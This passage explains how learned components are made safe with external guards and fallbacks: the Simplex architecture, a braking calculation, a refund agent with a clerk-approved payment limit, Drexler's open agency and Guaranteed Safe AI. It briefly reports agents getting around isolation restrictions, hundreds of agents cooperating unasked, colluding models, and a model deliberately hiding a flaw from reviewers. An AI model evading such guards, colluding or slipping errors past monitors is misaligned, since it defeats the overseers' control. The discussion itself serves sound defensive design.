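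Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), specialists in the safety of critical computer systems, apply the idea to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In their *dependability perspective*, people who approve a critical system need a nearly complete understanding of how it works, how it could do harm and what prevents the harm. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and testing can't replace that understanding, so they recommend treating the network as an untrusted black box and designing the system so that safety depends on it as little as possible. The assurance comes from *guards*, which are simple, well-understood parts that check or limit what the learned component can cause. Several layers of protection, or *defence in depth*, keep a single failure from causing an accident.

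The rival *trustworthiness perspective* tries to make the network itself good enough through better training, testing and analysis. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) accepts that both approaches have merit and might work well together. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares relying on further training to having a fox guard the henhouse. The later *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the alignment of opaque systems an intractable problem and urges developers to stop attempting it. One reason it gives is that a language model has a huge number of faults that are each rare, so further training can't remove them all.

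The case for building a system that needs less from its learned component is strongest for rare disasters, which testing can hardly measure. It is a weaker reason to stop improving the model, because a guard that misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000 will let ten times as many through if the model produces ten times as many.

### A complicated controller and a simple one

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis Sha supervised, summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

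Sha used sorting as an illustration, and his approach also deals with Flint's example of a sorting network whose mistakes would kill people. A short program can check that the network's output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. If the output fails the check, or the network takes too long, the system falls back on insertion sort, which we know is correct. Even if the network were wrong half the time, the system would never output a wrong list. But insertion sort can take about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, so a bad network would make the system much slower.

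A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because its safety depends on what happens next. A Simplex design for a vehicle therefore has to determine whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle back to safety. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner drives until the instructor has to take over, and the hard part is deciding when that is.

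The simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the complicated one's job. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the simple controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a roll and a pull. The complicated controller in such a design can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.

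*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms used in the switching rule. A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit. It is *recoverable* if the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe from then on. A car five metres from a wall and travelling at 72 kilometres an hour is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The system therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable.

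### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller is driving at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake as hard as possible. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, then reduce the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs

20 × 0.3 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres

to stop, so its state is recoverable as long as the obstacle is at least 31 metres away.

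The guard must switch a little earlier than that, because the learned controller stays in charge until the next check. Suppose the guard checks ten times a second and the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the car travels another 2.0 metres before the next check and speeds up to 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 31.8 metres to stop. If the radar can also be wrong by a metre, the total is

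2.0 + 31.8 + 1.0 = 34.8 metres

The rule at this speed is to brake whenever the radar shows an obstacle less than 35 metres away.

This calculation holds however the learned controller works. Even if the controller accelerated towards every obstacle, the car would still stop in time. But the calculation assumes a dry road. On a wet surface where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 56 metres to stop. If the guard starts braking at 34 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 48 kilometres an hour. A cautious designer could make the guard always assume a wet road and start braking at 61 metres. On dry roads, the car would then brake hard for many obstacles that the learned controller had plenty of time to steer around.

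The guard also makes the system easier to test. Suppose the learned controller drives at an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop the car once in 10,000 such emergencies. If the two failures are independent, the car has a collision of this kind once in

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours

That is a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, the target one automotive engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) was working towards. By the rule of three, engineers would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure to support the figure directly. With a guard, they need about 30,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 staged emergencies for the guard. But the staged emergencies must resemble those the controller will cause. If the controller mostly drives at obstacles in heavy rain, which also lengthens the braking distance, the two failures have a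 common cause and their rates can't simply be multiplied.

Sometimes engineers can't prove in advance that even the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks made while the system runs can replace that proof. Before the system carries out a risky command, it checks that a complete escape plan would still work afterwards. If the check fails, it follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks provided both the commands and the escape plans for groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

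### Guards with nowhere safe to go, or no reliable view

The switching rule depends on a simple controller that can reach a safe state and stay there. Without one, there are no recoverable states, and the rule can't keep the system safe. A car can usually reach a safe state by stopping, though if it stops suddenly on a motorway it may be hit from behind. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so after Auto GCAS pulls it away from a hillside, somebody still has to fly it home.

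A guard also needs information about its surroundings. A geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, needs only the drone's position, which satellite navigation provides without any learned component. But a guard that checks a car's planned route for collisions needs the positions of other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard built by traditional methods can still rely on a learned component for its view of the road. The guard then can't account for road users that the component fails to detect.

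In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to American accident investigators, when she was more than 100 metres away. The car could have stopped in about a third of that distance. But the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, and the person employed to take over in an emergency was looking at her phone.

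One remedy is a guard with its own simple sensor. Radar can detect something solid ahead without a network to identify it, and Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for automatic braking of this sort within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. The guard's behaviour is crude, however, and it may brake for a harmless object, or brake hard where slowing a little earlier would have been enough.

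They suggest adding a middle layer to make such stops rarer. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second learned system, with a simpler model of the road, detects only a possible hazard and moves the car into another lane, so the radar guard doesn't have to slam on the brakes. Nobody can prove that the second system is reliable, but the radar guard guarantees safety, so the second system only has to reduce the number of emergencies that reach the guard.

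Using a second AI system as a check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. One of the engineers in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted one AI system to produce software and another to produce its guardrails, much as companies have someone besides the programmer test code. Knight and Leveson's experiment and the studies of shared errors among language models suggest that using separate systems will help less than he hoped.

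### What this means for language models

Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they call language models "completely unpredictable". Their reason is that a language model has no model of the world and matches its words to the world only through statistical associations, whereas a self-driving car builds an explicit picture of the road, which a guard can use. But they allow in the same paper that language models may have picked up implicit models of the world, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a world model. Assessors can also forecast a language model's success much better than chance.

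But their practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. If people can't say when a model will fail, they need something outside the model to catch the failures. For some tasks, ordinary software can do this. A model can write a program and an argument that the program is correct, and a separate verifier can look for a proof. If the verifier finds an input that breaks the program, it can return that input to the model for another attempt. To look for racial bias, an owner can run the same case several times, changing only the stated race, and compare the decisions.

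General office work is harder to check. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the standard for much of it as "I know it when I see it", so nobody can write the check down. The checker will probably have to be another AI system, and they want it to be different from the one it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. The owner might then reasonably ask why the checker isn't doing the work itself. One answer is that judging finished work can be easier than producing it, but that isn't true of every task.

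### The refund agent with a payment limit

The shop owner now takes away the agent's access to the bank. The agent writes a proposed refund, and the payment software sends the money. If a refund would bring the total refunded on an order above $1,000, the software holds the payment until a clerk approves it.

If the learned component had made no large errors on last spring's 180,000 requests, she could have claimed only that it would make at most twelve a year, and she can accept only one. With the clerk checking its proposals, twelve wrong ones a year are acceptable as long as he approves no more than one of them. By the rule of three, she can test this by mixing 36 wrong proposals in with the real ones and checking that he rejects them all. She therefore needs 180,000 old requests and 36 planted errors, instead of the 2.2 million requests she would have needed without the clerk.

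| Part of the system | Requirement without the limit | Requirement with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, payments above $1,000 | 1 wrong payment in 730,000 requests | 1 wrong proposal in about 60,000 requests |
| Payment software | Send what the agent orders | Hold every large payment until the clerk approves it |
| Clerk | None | Miss at most 1 wrong proposal in 12 |
| Agent, smaller errors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |

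The payment software must work every time, but it is only a few lines of code, which the owner can read and test with orders just above and below $1,000. It works the same way for sofas as for kettles. The clerk, however, may let more errors through when the goods change. If the agent is ten times worse with furniture, the clerk will see 120 wrong proposals a year and, at the same miss rate, approve ten of them.

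The limit doesn't change the last row of the table, because it doesn't prevent smaller errors. Suppose an update leads the agent to refund $8 of postage that the shop doesn't owe on 1,500 orders a day. The shop loses $12,000 a day, though no payment comes near the limit. The clerk who rechecks 100 random refunds a day would notice this at once. He would probably miss one customer who had found a phrase that gets the agent to refund $900 the shop doesn't owe, and fifty such customers in a day would cost the shop $45,000. A cap on the shop's total daily refunds would reduce that loss, but it would also delay refunds to honest customers in the week after Christmas.

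The limit has to cover every way money can leave. If it applied to single payments instead of whole orders, two payments of $900 would get past it. If the agent can also issue gift cards or change the recorded price of an order, it can cause a large loss without making a large payment. It could do so without intending to, since a supplier that trains it to close cases quickly may teach it that cases close sooner when the refund is below $1,000. The owner could look for an unusual number of refunds just under the limit. In July, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to isolate them, which is a reason not to assume that a barrier has no gaps just because nobody has seen one.

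The clerk is probably the weakest part. If the shop has 20 large refunds a day, he will review about 7,300 proposals a year, of which twelve are wrong, so he can go a month without finding an error. People in that position tend to stop looking carefully, as the Uber driver did. If he misses half of the wrong proposals, six large errors a year will get through. The owner therefore has to keep planting errors after the first trial, which also gives the clerk something to find.

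The clerk also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent has looked up the wrong order, its summary will describe that order accurately, and the proposed refund will look right. A guard that relies on a car's learned picture of the road has the same fault. The payment software should fetch the customer's message and order records itself, and the clerk should work out the refund from those before he sees the agent's figure. That makes each approval slower. At five minutes each, 20 approvals a day take an hour and 40 minutes.

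### Drexler's open agency

The redesigned shop divides one job among a model, some software and a clerk. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes a similar division for much larger projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, with AI models doing most of the work. He contrasts this with the picture of AI as a single agent that has its own goals, plans internally and carries out its plans itself.

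In an open agency, people state a goal, several different models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Further models then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate monitors report on the results. Even if all the models are opaque, the plans must be clear, because the models that carry them out have to read them and reviewers can reject a badly explained plan. Drexler argues that imperfect models do less damage in this arrangement because no single model both devises a plan and carries it out.

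Commenters on the proposal worried that it would be slow and expensive. One estimated that it would take 10 to 20 times as much computing power as a single model, and thought this worthwhile wherever someone would be held responsible for the damage. Another objected that a system made of well-behaved parts can still go wrong as a whole, for example because every part does better with a larger budget. The first commenter replied that deception leaves a record, and that people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. That is a reason to avoid obvious lies, but it doesn't address the objection, which was about parts that don't lie.

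Nate Soares of MIRI had made a more basic criticism of attempts to split AI into separate services. He argued that either the parts are too limited to do what makes advanced AI valuable, or one of them is so capable that it contains the whole alignment problem. Drexler says that models of any capability could fill any role in his design, so the second possibility is the one that matters. If a very capable model designs a drug factory, for example, the reviewers may be unable to find a flaw it deliberately included.

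Whether other models of similar ability would find the flaw depends on whether they share the first model's blind spots and whether they would cooperate with it. Drexler has argued that collusion among such systems is fragile under conditions that are easy to arrange. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents cooperated without being asked to. But most of the activity came from one model, the agents had the same goal, and they had found a way to communicate. An open agency would use different models with different tasks and restrict their contact. A few of the agents also refused to take part, so the incident partly supports Drexler's argument and partly counts against it.

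David Dalrymple, who had proposed his own version of an open agency, gave Soares a different answer. He accepted that one part might contain most of the intelligence, but thought people could direct it with formal specifications and check its designs against them. He also accepted that this would avoid rather than solve the problem of building a system that people would happily defer to forever.

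### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues developed this answer into a family of proposals in 2024 under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI". Each has three parts:

- a formal *safety specification*, which states what must not happen
- a *world model*, which describes how actions affect the world
- a *verifier*, which establishes that what the AI system does will meet the specification in that model

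The aim is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach.

This would guard against far more than a payment limit does. A planner could be completely opaque, because people would rely on the verifier, and checking a proof is usually much simpler than inventing a plan. But the guarantee would be only as good as the world model. Suppose the shop's model assumes that a sofa is back in the warehouse once a driver has scanned its return label. The verifier could prove that the shop never refunds a sofa it hasn't received, and the shop would still refund a customer who put the label on a box of bricks.

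Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception among AI safety frameworks, most of which they think rely on weak testing and adjustments to the model. But they criticize it for covering only three of the eight steps they list for building a critical system: describing the environment, stating safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It leaves out searching for hazards, checking that the requirements address all of them, and making the overall case for trusting the system. They consider these omitted steps the most difficult and the most likely to fail.

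They say the failures behind modern aircraft accidents came from safety requirements that didn't deal with the hazards, and that none came from failing to verify that the system met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a faulty sensor led the software to push the nose down. The engineers hadn't properly considered what would happen if that one sensor failed, so proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

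The criticism is fair, but aviation's good record on verification comes from software that engineers can read. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that learned components are hard to verify, so a verifier that could handle such components would fill a gap. AI developers would still have to think of everything that could go wrong before they write the specification, as aircraft designers do.

### What guards cost, and what they can't check

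Every guard stops some good actions along with the bad ones, and when dangers are rare, most of its interventions are mistakes. Suppose the learned driver in the braking example heads for an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the radar guard brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000. The guard then makes ten needless emergency stops for each crash it prevents. If more than one in ten of those stops causes a rear-end crash as bad as the one prevented, the car is safer without the guard.

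A system can also get stuck in its fallback. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller in the traditional Simplex design stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. A delivery robot would then remain safe but make few deliveries. The paper's design retrains the learned controller on the commands that caused the switch and later returns control to it. This restores some of the robot's usefulness, but engineers also have to show that the return is safe, and the retrained controller differs from the one they tested.

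The owner can adjust this tradeoff by changing her limit. At $100, the clerk would check far more refunds and the agent could do less harm, but she would be paying him to do much of the job she bought the agent to do. At $5,000, the clerk would have little to check, but a single mistake by the agent could cost five times as much as it can now.

Some goals are hard to check however the check is configured. To tell whether a table arrived damaged, someone has to look at the photographs, and a clerk who looks at all of them has done the most difficult part of the agent's work. Finding pedestrians is similar, since a guard that could do it reliably would be the component engineers have not been able to build.

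A system may still be able to limit the damage from a decision that nobody can check. A car can drive slowly where its view is poor, and the shop can pay doubtful claims as store credit, which is easier to cancel than a bank transfer. Small, reversible steps let people see the result before committing further. This works when mistakes show up quickly. If the owner asked the agent for a ten-year refund policy, she could try it on kettles for a month and drop it if it lost money. But she couldn't learn from that trial whether customers would still trust the shop in ten years, and she has no simpler way to find out.
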